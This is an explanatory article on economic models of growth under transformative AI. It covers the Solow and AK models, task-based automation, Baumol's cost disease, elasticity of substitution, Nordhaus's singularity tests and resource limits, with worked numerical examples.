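# Economic growth from transformative AI: the models, and the evidence that automation raises consumption growth

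## Growth, consumption and productivity: the basic ideas

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, it has averaged about 2 percent a year per person for some 150 years. Artificial intelligence (AI) might change that rate by letting machines do work that until now only people could do. Transformative AI is AI that can do so much human work that it could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some economists who model its effects expect it to add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, while others have written down models in which growth has no upper limit. They mostly start from the same textbook equations but disagree about a few of the quantities in them.

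### Output, and the part that households get

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts, defines it in its *Glossary "G"* as the market value of what labour and property in the country produce. Economists who study growth adjust GDP for inflation, so that a rise means more goods and services rather than just higher prices.

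Consumption is the part of output that households buy for their own use. BEA's *NIPA Handbook*, the manual for the accounts, lists it as personal consumption expenditures. Investment is spending on things that will help to produce more later, such as machines, buildings and software. The line between the two is partly a convention. Under the rules in BEA (2019), a business that buys a long-lasting asset is investing and a household that buys a long-lasting good is consuming, so the same van is investment for a plumbing firm and consumption for a family. BEA moved the line in 2013, when it began to count research and development as investment. For questions about AI it helps to keep research separate again, because a new idea and a new machine do different things for an economy:

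Y = C + I + R

Y is output, C is consumption, I is investment in capital, and R is spending on research. Government purchases count as C, I or R depending on their purpose, and the equation leaves out foreign trade.

Consumption growth is the yearly rise in the inflation-adjusted goods and services that households consume, per person. It equals output growth only while the shares of C, I and R stay put. Suppose output rises from 100 to 105 in a year when firms are building data centres, and the share going to investment and research climbs from 25 to 30 percent. Consumption then goes from 75 to 73.5. The economy has grown by 5 percent and households have 2 percent less. (How people trade consumption now against consumption later is the subject of the Euler equation, which ties expected consumption growth to the interest rate.)

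### Why saving alone cannot keep growth going

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. The simplest ones have two: capital K, meaning machines, buildings and the like, and labour L, meaning hours of work. A common example is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, and doubling output with the same workers takes eight times the capital. This pattern is called diminishing returns to capital. A second computer on the same desk, for example, adds less than the first. The exponent of one third matches the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, put the capital share at about a third across the developed world over a long period. The rest, the labour share, goes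 to workers.

The remaining letter, A, is total factor productivity (TFP). Its growth is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. If capital grows by 3 percent in a year, hours of work by 1 percent and output by 2.5 percent, capital accounts for 1 point of the output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves roughly 0.8 for TFP. Because TFP is what is left over, it includes the effects of better management and measurement error as well as inventions.

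Now hold A and L fixed, and let people save a constant share s of output and invest it. A constant share d of the capital stock wears out every year. Capital then changes each year by

sY − dK

Wear and tear grows in proportion to capital, while output, and therefore saving, grows more slowly than capital. Eventually all new investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. With A and L set to 1, output settles at the square root of s/d. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out, output settles at 2, of which households consume 1.6. If they double their saving rate to 40 percent, output rises by 41 percent to 2.83, but consumption rises by only 6 percent to 1.70, because households now consume 60 percent of output instead of 80 percent.

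This is the textbook Solow model, in which the fixed supply of workers limits growth. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, makes the same point about real economies, where labour is probably the only key input that people cannot readily scale up as the economy grows. Machines that could do all the work would remove this constraint, which explains the interest in them.

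### How easily one thing replaces another

How strongly returns diminish depends on how well machines can substitute for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one good falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they buy by σ percent. Trammell and Korinek illustrate one extreme with left and right shoes. However cheap left shoes become, nobody buys more of them than of right ones, so σ is zero. At the other extreme, σ is infinite for two neighbouring filling stations that sell the same petrol, because every driver goes to the cheaper one however small the price difference.

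Food is an intermediate case, with σ below one. When food was scarce, people spent a large part of their income on it, and as it became plentiful, its share of spending fell. In general, when the elasticity is below one, goods that become abundant lose share of spending to those that remain scarce.

For production, the standard formula with equal weights on capital and labour is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

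Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output, and capital then increases a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. Output rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and no amount of capital can make it double. A fairly small change in σ therefore determines whether adding capital alone can keep raising output or whether the fixed supply of labour caps it.

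Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude from the empirical literature that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is at most one today, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey. If that is right, growth per person cannot come from accumulating machines alone. It also needs technology that makes each hour of work more productive, and in rich countries such technology has improved by about 2 percent a year.

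Many models of AI apply σ to tasks instead. A task is a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do, and output comes from combining many tasks. When σ is below one, every task is needed, and a single task that nobody can speed up, called a weak link, may limit total output however cheap the others become.

### Two percent a year, through electricity and computers

Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, plots US GDP per person over 150 years on a scale where steady growth appears as a straight line. A line rising at 2 percent a year fits remarkably well. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, highlights two departures, the Great Depression and the rebound during the Second World War, but income returned to the line. Over 150 years, 2 percent annual growth makes people about 19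 times as rich.

Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived over this period, but none of them raised the trend rate of growth. Computing is the most striking example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

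Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may be what kept growth from falling below 2 percent. The straight line is equally consistent with the view that great inventions do not matter for growth, because it does not show what would have happened without electricity.

Jones has some evidence for the second reading. In a rough accounting of US growth since the 1950s, Jones attributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points to TFP, 0.5 to rising education and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. (This TFP figure is larger than the usual one because it includes the contribution of capital that merely keeps pace with output.) Of the 1.3 points, 0.7 come from devoting more of the economy to research, 0.3 from putting people in jobs that suit them better and 0.3 from population growth. Most of these sources must run out, since neither years of schooling nor the share of the economy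 that goes to research can rise forever. Only the 0.3 points from population growth could last in Jones's theory, and population growth is slowing. Jones warns that the contribution of research is more uncertain than a single number suggests. But if the accounting is roughly right, 2 percent is a poor guide to growth without AI, and AI might be contributing a great deal even if growth only stayed at 2 percent.

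A longer view of history also weakens the case for treating 2 percent as a law. Trammell and Korinek point out that the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, contrasts 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies with 10,000 years in which growth in world output sped up a great deal. Extrapolating from the invention of farming, rather than from 1870, therefore gives a forecast of accelerating growth instead of steady growth.

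### Growth rates and one-off gains

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in levels over time. Something growing at g percent a year doubles in about 70/g years, though this formula gives too short a time when g is very high.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.56 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
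| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

A forecast that AI will double incomes in 15 years implies average growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the historical rate. A tenfold rise over the same period would require 16.6 percent a year.

Many forecasts describe a level effect, a one-off gain that makes the economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose AI makes an economy 10 percent more productive, and firms need ten years to put it to use. Growth rises by about one point, from 2 to 3 percent, for those ten years. An economy that began at 100 reaches 134 instead of 122. Growth then returns to 2 percent. After twenty years the figures are 164 and 149, and the gap is still 10 percent. With a growth effect, the extra point would be permanent, and after fifty years people would be about 63 percent richer than without it.

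In year five both economies would be growing at 3 percent, so their growth rates would not distinguish them. This makes it hard to infer the long-run effects of AI from a few good years of data. It also means that the speed of adoption matters as much to a short-run forecast as the size of the gain. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19 percent higher. That gain would add 0.9 percentage points to annual growth if spread over twenty years, or almost 1.8 if spread over ten.

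### Faster, explosive and infinite

Faster growth could mean 3 percent a year instead of 2. Explosive growth means about ten times today's rate in rich countries, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive only if world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recovery from a collapse.

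Explosive growth by this definition need not last, so a large enough level effect can qualify. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth is that a great deal of automation within a short period could cause a very large one-time rise in output. To sustain growth of 30 percent a year, that rise would have to make output 3.7 times as high over five years, or almost 14 times as high over a decade.

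A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a claim about the shape of the path. Let the growth rate itself depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = c × Y^p

If p is zero, output grows at a constant rate. Even at 30 percent a year, which is explosive, output remains finite at every date. If p is above zero, each increase in output speeds up the next one. If p = 1, for example, the growth rate doubles whenever output does. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes half a year and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

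Growth on such a path can stay slow for a long time. If it starts at 2 percent a year and p = 1, the solution reaches infinity in year 50, but growth is only 4 percent by year 25 and does not pass 30 percent until about year 47. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against a singularity, and very fast growth would also be weak evidence for one.

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but remains finite at any given moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Only Type II is a singularity in the strict sense, though writers who predict "the singularity" often mean Type I.

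Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules out literally infinite growth, and that the live possibility is an economy that follows such a curve for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. World population offers a precedent, because a hyperbola described its acceleration well for centuries but did not show how the acceleration would end. In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though the choice of day was a joke. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) retells the story in connection with AI. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the hyperbolic pattern in the historical data, but replaces the infinity with a peak around 2030.

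Researchers use the term "explosive growth" loosely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when feedback from automated research is strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to new ideas. Their definition depends on whether growth keeps accelerating, while Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent threshold depends only on how fast the economy grows, so an economy could meet either definition without meeting the other.

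## When machines can do all the work of production

The fixed supply of workers, which limits growth in the Solow model, would no longer matter if an economy could build machines that do everything a worker does. This route to faster growth needs no new ideas, only machines that can fill every job in production. (Automating some tasks and leaving others to people gives different results, as does automating research.)

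### From diminishing returns to constant returns

Take the production function with exponents of one third on capital and two thirds on labour, where doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent. Now let firms buy machine workers, each of which does the work of one person. Machine workers are a kind of capital, so when a firm's capital doubles it can buy twice the ordinary equipment and twice the machine workers. Once machine workers far outnumber people, that comes to doubling both inputs, which doubles output. Output is then proportional to capital:

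Y = AK

Here A means output per unit of capital per year, not TFP as before.

Suppose again that people save a constant share s of output, and that a share δ of capital wears out each year (depreciation, written d in the Solow example). Capital changes by sY − δK. Putting AK in place of Y turns this into sAK − δK, or (sA − δ)K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth rate = sA − δ

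Output is a fixed multiple of capital and consumption is a fixed share of output, so both grow at this rate too. Growth never slows, because output per unit of capital stays at A however much capital accumulates. A higher saving rate therefore raises the long-run growth rate, whereas in the Solow model it raises only the long-run level of output.

Full automation does not by itself imply explosive growth. Suppose the saving rate s is 0.3 and the depreciation rate δ is 0.05. If a unit of capital produces 0.29 units of output a year, growth is 0.3 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 3.7 percent a year, and the economy doubles in 19 years. If it produces 1.0, growth is 25 percent and the economy doubles in about three years. If it produces less than about 0.17, the capital stock shrinks.

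### What a machine worker would have to cost

The price of a robot largely determines A. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, firms divide their capital between equipment and robots to maximize output. With the exponents above, a third of the capital goes to equipment and two thirds to robots, and each halving of a robot's price raises A by 59 percent. For A to rise from 0.29 to 1.0, the price has to fall by about 84 percent.

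Erdil and Besiroglu estimate costs in dollars for a similar model, using a US capital stock of $70 trillion, a workforce of 165 million and an exponent of 0.7 on labour. Leaving out depreciation and technical progress, they find that growth reaches 30 percent a year if a machine worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000. With s at 0.3, the maximum cost is about $27,000, which corresponds to A = 1.0. By the same formula, A = 0.29 corresponds to a cost of about $157,000 per machine worker.

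To estimate the actual cost, they start from a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computing cost about $15,000 per machine worker. A high-end estimate of the brain's computation is ten times larger, which raises the cost to about $150,000. Neither figure includes a body, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost on the order of $100,000. The table applies their formula to these prices, with s = 0.3 and δ = 0.05.

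| Machine worker | Price | A | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only, high estimate of the brain | $150,000 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Computing, best guess, plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 0.36 | 6% |
| Price at which A reaches 1.0 | $27,000 | 1.00 | 25% |
| Computing only, best guess | $15,000 | 1.50 | 40% |

The best guess implies that computers were already cheap enough in 2023, but there was no software that could do a whole job with that much computing, and no cheap robot for manual jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for the price of computing. At that rate, a sixfold fall takes six or seven years. They expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, but find it hard to predict by how much.

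Growth could fall below the figures in the table for two reasons. First, a rush to buy machine workers would bid up the price of chips, which the calculation holds constant. Second, computers wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If δ were 0.3 instead of 0.05, an economy with A = 1.0 would not grow, because replacing old machines would absorb all its savings. Erdil and Besiroglu find that with depreciation near 30 percent, explosive growth at the $15,000 price requires a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

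A deeper objection, which Erdil and Besiroglu also consider, is that adding workers who make the same products resembles population growth without the additional consumers, and it is not obvious that a fixed number of people could enjoy a hundred times as much of what they already buy. They grant that this would make explosive growth harder if AI did little for research. But they reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over, and that the technology to do so already exists. This reply seems right for a long period of growth, but not for growth without end.

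### Constant growth, or accelerating growth

Trammell and Korinek's general case keeps people in the formula:

Y = AK + BL

L is the number of human workers and B is what each of them produces. A can also be read as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If A is constant, growth settles at a constant rate, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as machines multiply. Growth may be many times faster than today's, but there is no singularity because nothing makes the growth rate keep rising.

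Technical progress would make growth in an automated economy accelerate. If A starts at 0.29 and improves by 2 percent a year, capital at first grows by 3.7 percent a year. It grows by 12 percent a year after 35 years and by 30 percent after 70. Output grows 2 points faster than capital throughout. In today's economy, the same 2 percent of progress supports steady growth. Growth in the automated economy remains finite at every date, which makes this a Type I explosion in the terms of Aghion, Jones and Jones.

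Capital accumulation alone can sustain growth even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, provided the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour is above one. Output per unit of capital then falls only to a floor. In the equal-weights formula with σ = 2, it falls from 1 towards 0.25 as capital accumulates. With the saving and depreciation rates used above, growth slows from 25 percent to 2.5 percent and stays there. When σ is one or less, there is no floor, and growth stops unless technology improves. Knowing only that σ is above one is of little help in predicting how fast growth will be.

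Rapid growth in machines also doesn't guarantee rapid growth in consumption. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can be built without human labour, but making consumer goods still takes people. If the exponents in the consumer sector are one third for capital and two thirds for labour, consumption grows at a third of the rate of capital, so 25 percent growth in machines raises consumption by about 8 percent. If σ in that sector is below one, consumption growth remains tied to improvements in human productivity, however fast the number of machines grows. Household consumption could therefore grow much more slowly than total output during a boom in robots and data centres.

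Firms would start buying machine workers well before they were cheap enough for explosive growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots become profitable once capital per worker is high enough relative to their price. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply $424,000 of capital per American worker. If labour's exponent is 0.7, a machine that fully replaces a worker would then be profitable at any price below about $1 million. At that price A would be about 0.08, too low for machines to sustain growth by themselves. Wages rise as economies grow, so even a machine whose price never fell would eventually become profitable. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it.

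The analysis so far takes the saving rate as given, though households choose how much to save. It also ignores whose income the savings come from. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model a transition in which workers' savings finance some of the machines that replace them. If automation cuts wages quickly, it can reduce the savings that fund it. Automation becomes self-sustaining, which they call breakaway, when savings from capital and machine-labour income cover the investment that further automation needs. More automation can bring the economy closer to this point even when it lowers output slightly, because it moves income towards the owners of machines. Breakaway is a condition on how automation is financed, and an economy could meet it without growing explosively.

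### Nordhaus's model and his tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) asked whether computers were already pushing the economy down this path. The price of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, with no visible effect on the trend of overall growth. Nordhaus explains that this can happen if σ between information capital (such as computers and software) and other inputs is below one. Spending then shifts to whatever remains scarce, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering for growth. If σ is above one, production shifts towards computers, and growth accelerates because computers help to produce more computers.

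Nordhaus's simulation has a constant number of workers, σ of 1.25, and technology that makes capital 10 percent more effective each year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, because machines remain imperfect substitutes for people, so workers become more valuable as machines multiply. Even so, workers' share of output falls toward zero. Nordhaus calls this a singularity and dates it from the year growth passes 20 percent, though by the stricter definition it is a Type I explosion.

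Nordhaus also examined whether changes in household spending could speed up growth. If people spent a growing share of their budgets on goods whose prices were falling fast, total consumption growth would rise towards the rate of the fastest-improving industries. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose budget share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards those goods could not have produced a singularity, since growth would have levelled off at the rate of the fastest-improving industries.

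Nordhaus proposed six tests for production and found that two pointed weakly towards a singularity. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is a more detailed update that follows twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. The last column gives its ratings as of 1 July 2026.

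| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Dropped as hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising faster than output | No | Dropped, could go either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
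| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | Dropped for now as hard to measure |

Nordhaus arrived at a date of around 2100 by linear extrapolation. The capital share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100, the level at which growth passed 20 percent in the simulation. Nordhaus called the exercise primitive, and linear extrapolation is poorly suited to a process defined by acceleration. The projection is therefore weaker evidence against a near-term singularity than the fact that productivity growth has not sped up.

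An indicator can be rated "strong evidence" in the last column merely by continuing a long-running rise, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each series with a range simulated from data up to 2019, on the assumption that any trend went flat after 2010. The lab describes both series rated strong, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical trends. Output and productivity growth show no break, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation overall.

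The lab's most direct measure of the Y = AK condition is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up paying for capital instead of labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without people. The share is flat or slightly falling, so the industry that builds the machines still needs people about as much as before. The share could stay flat until late and then rise, since firms may install automated production lines quickly once they work.

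### When production generates its own data

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) get a true singularity without assuming that σ is above one or that technology improves on its own. In their model, doing a task produces data on how to do it, and AI trained on that data gets better at the task. Machine productivity in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η is between zero and one. With η at 0.2, the value in their simulations, doubling the data makes machines 15 percent more productive. Firms hand a task to machines when that becomes cheaper than paying people.

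If the stock of capital is fixed, this process is slow. In the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. For η = 0.2, each halving of that share eventually takes about fifteen times as long as all the time before it. Growth also fades, because each further gain needs more data than the last.

Letting capital accumulate reverses the result. In a simplified version where machines already do every task and nothing wears out, capital is the saved part of all past output and data is proportional to all past output, so the two double together. Doubling capital alone would double output, and the extra data raises it another 15 percent, to 2.3 times its original level. Each round of investment therefore yields more than the one before.

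This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with the growth rate proportional to Y^(1/6) when η is 0.2. Output has to rise 64-fold for the growth rate to double, so growth accelerates slowly at first. In the stripped-down economy, output becomes infinite after about 160 years if growth starts at 3.7 percent, and after 24 years if it starts at 25 percent. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output and consumption also become unbounded in finite time in the fuller model, even when capital wears out quickly and tasks are strong complements. Data never wears out in their model, so A eventually becomes large enough to outweigh any rate of depreciation.

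The proof depends on machine productivity rising forever as data accumulates. Farboodi and colleagues base that on research showing that language models' errors shrink steadily with more training data, and they call the step from fewer errors to higher economic productivity a substantial assumption. If there is a limit to how well a task can be done, and extra data stops helping, A levels off and the economy returns to constant growth at sA − δ. The model also omits land and energy, and a scarce input that nobody can produce would bring back diminishing returns.

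### Land, energy and minerals

How much a fixed resource matters depends on how easily machines can substitute for it. Trammell and Korinek begin with the middle case, where the elasticity of substitution σ between natural resources and everything else is 1. Resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If their exponent is 0.05 and machines do all the work, output is proportional to K^0.95, so returns to capital diminish again, but only slightly. In an economy that starts with A = 1.0 and 25 percent growth, capital would have to grow about 48,000-fold before the growth rate halved.

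Fixed land rules out accelerating growth in this model. Without technical progress, growth eventually stops. With it, growth settles at the rate of TFP growth divided by the resource share, so 1 percent TFP growth and a 5 percent resource share give growth of 20 percent a year. That is more than ten times the 1.5 percent that the same TFP growth gives in an economy with a fixed workforce and a capital share of one third.

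If σ is instead below one, output has an upper limit. With σ = 0.5 and the same 5 percent starting share, that limit is twenty times the starting level, however much machinery is added. If this economy also starts with A = 1.0, output rises about sevenfold in the first eleven years, an average of 19 percent a year, then slows and stops growing at about 17 times its starting level. Even a tight resource limit would thus allow a decade of growth close to the explosive threshold, though the whole episode would be a very large level effect rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

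Physical quantities suggest a similar amount of room for growth. Trammell and Korinek note that human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the earth's surface, and that the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so their supply depends mostly on energy for mining and refining. Erdil and Besiroglu find that land is tighter. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so output could rise by a factor of nearly 70 even if land use had to grow in step with it. That would take 16 years at 30 percent growth. They think such inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

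Nordhaus is even more optimistic and points out that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the first electronic computers. But the energy needed for houses, meals and journeys, which make up much of what households consume, has not fallen nearly as much.

The speed of growth may matter more than the planet's total resources. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that σ between energy and other inputs is far below one over short periods and rises considerably over longer ones, as people replace equipment and find ways to use less energy. An economy that doubles every three years would have little time for such adjustments, so the low short-run values of σ would apply, and resource prices could rise steeply long before land or sunlight ran out.

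## Automation task by task, and the work left to people

Machines usually take over work one task at a time. A combine harvester threshes the grain, but someone still has to decide what to plant. Economists describe this with a task model, in which output combines many tasks and firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. In this model, when machines can do most tasks but not all of them, the economy's gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks.

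### Machines, wages and a puzzle about growth

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied inventions that save labour but require more capital. These inventions are profitable only where labour is expensive. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, each form costs $3, so the firm won't replace the clerk with a machine that costs $4 a form. If the wage rises to $45, each form costs $4.50 and the firm switches to the machine. Zeira found that only highly productive countries adopt such machines, which widens their lead over other countries.

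In the simplest version of the model, σ is exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues show that output is then

Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do. If people invest a constant share of output, long-run growth per person equals TFP growth divided by (1 − f). With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, by 2 percent when they do half and by 5 percent when they do 80 percent. The capital share equals f, so it should rise along with growth.

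This doesn't fit the historical record. Automation has gone on for at least 200 years, but for most of the twentieth century neither US growth nor the capital share showed much of a trend. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed an explanation in which people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead keep the list of tasks fixed and assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one.

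### Cost disease

If capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks, and labour evenly over the others, output is

Y = A × [f × (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5 and A = 1, this simplifies to

Y = 1 / [f²/K + (1 − f)²/L]

Suppose machines do half the tasks, and the economy has two units of capital and one of labour. Output is 2.67, and capital earns a third of it. Doubling the capital raises output by only 20 percent, to 3.2, and lowers capital's share of income to a fifth. The automated tasks become abundant and cheap, so a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that people do. Even infinite capital would raise output no higher than 4, because the tasks that people do are weak links that limit output.

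The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, such as farming, those industries tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and industries that improve slowly, including many services, gradually take up more of it.

Further automation counteracts the disease. If f rises from 50 to 59 percent while capital doubles, capital keeps its one-third share and output rises by 46 percent, compared with 20 percent if f stays at 50. Automation spreads capital more thinly over more tasks, but it also lets the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks, and when σ is below one the gain from concentrating labor is larger than the loss from spreading capital.

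### Steady automation, steady growth

Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can settle at a constant rate without any other technical progress. That rate equals the fraction divided by (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 percent growth. At that pace, people still do 37 percent of the original tasks after a century and 14 percent after two.

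Workers' share of income does not shrink the way their share of tasks does. If the economy grows 2 percent a year, invests 20 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, the capital share in this example settles at (0.02 + 0.05)/0.20, or 35 percent. Workers receive the other 65 percent while doing a vanishing share of the tasks, because those tasks are the scarce ones. Steady 2 percent growth and a stable capital share are therefore what one might see if automation were driving all growth, so they are not evidence that automation has mattered little.

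This balance is delicate, though, because it requires machines to take over new tasks without getting better at the old ones. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, technology also improves by 2 percent a year, and automation proceeds at the speed that keeps the capital share constant. Growth then rises every year. They come closer to recent American experience by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty years of pause, but a model like this can fit many different histories.

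If automation is fast enough, capital becomes the scarce input and its share of income rises toward 100 percent. In the example above, suppose that a unit of capital could produce one unit of output a year if machines did everything. Capital then becomes the scarce input if machines take over more than 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth approaches 15 percent, as in the Y = AK economy, although some tasks always remain for people.

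### What infinite productivity would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for how much the economy would gain if AI made some tasks infinitely productive. The formula needs only σ and s, where s is now those tasks' share of total costs today, not the saving rate.

In the production function above, each group of tasks contributes to Y^ρ in proportion to its share of costs. The tasks that AI will take over contribute s × Y^ρ, and the rest contribute (1 − s) × Y^ρ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so as the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity, their term falls to zero. This leaves

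(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ

and taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new Y / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work, the kind a remote worker could do on a computer. The table applies the formula to these two shares and to two larger ones.

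| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half of everything (s = 50%) | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| All but a twentieth (s = 95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent where the table has 19. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative 19 percent gain from replacing half of the economy's inputs, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

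These are startlingly small numbers for infinite productivity, and I think it is easy to read too much into them.

The software figure is the value of making what software already does free. Better software matters mainly because it can take over tasks that people do now, which raises s. The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. If the displaced cognitive workers instead moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour on those tasks would double. Automating cognitive work would then raise output by 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 100 percent at σ = 0.5.

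The formula also implies that the large gains come late. At σ = 0.3, doubling output requires machines to take over tasks that make up 80 percent of costs, and a tenfold rise requires 99.5 percent. At σ = 0.5, the figures are 50 and 90 percent. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

### If some tasks are never automated

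Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run cases. In one, people must always do some fraction of tasks, say 5 percent. They suggest that over the next several decades these tasks might include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Output can still rise a great deal as machines take over everything else, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. Workers end up with nearly all income because what machines make is almost free.

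If machines can instead do every task from some date on, output becomes Y = AK, where K is capital and A keeps rising as the machines improve. The growth rate then rises without limit, and capital's share of income goes to 100 percent.

The share of tasks done by people might also shrink towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti built examples of this case in which growth explodes and others in which it stays finite. In their main version, capital's share of income stays at about 36 percent.

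When Jones and Tonetti simulate the three cases with parameters from US business history, the growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. It may therefore be a long time before we can tell from the data which case we are in.

### What is known about σ

Most of the evidence concerns a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean estimate of 0.3 from a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. They treat such estimates as an upper bound on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it in tasks that machines already do, and they also automate more tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ.

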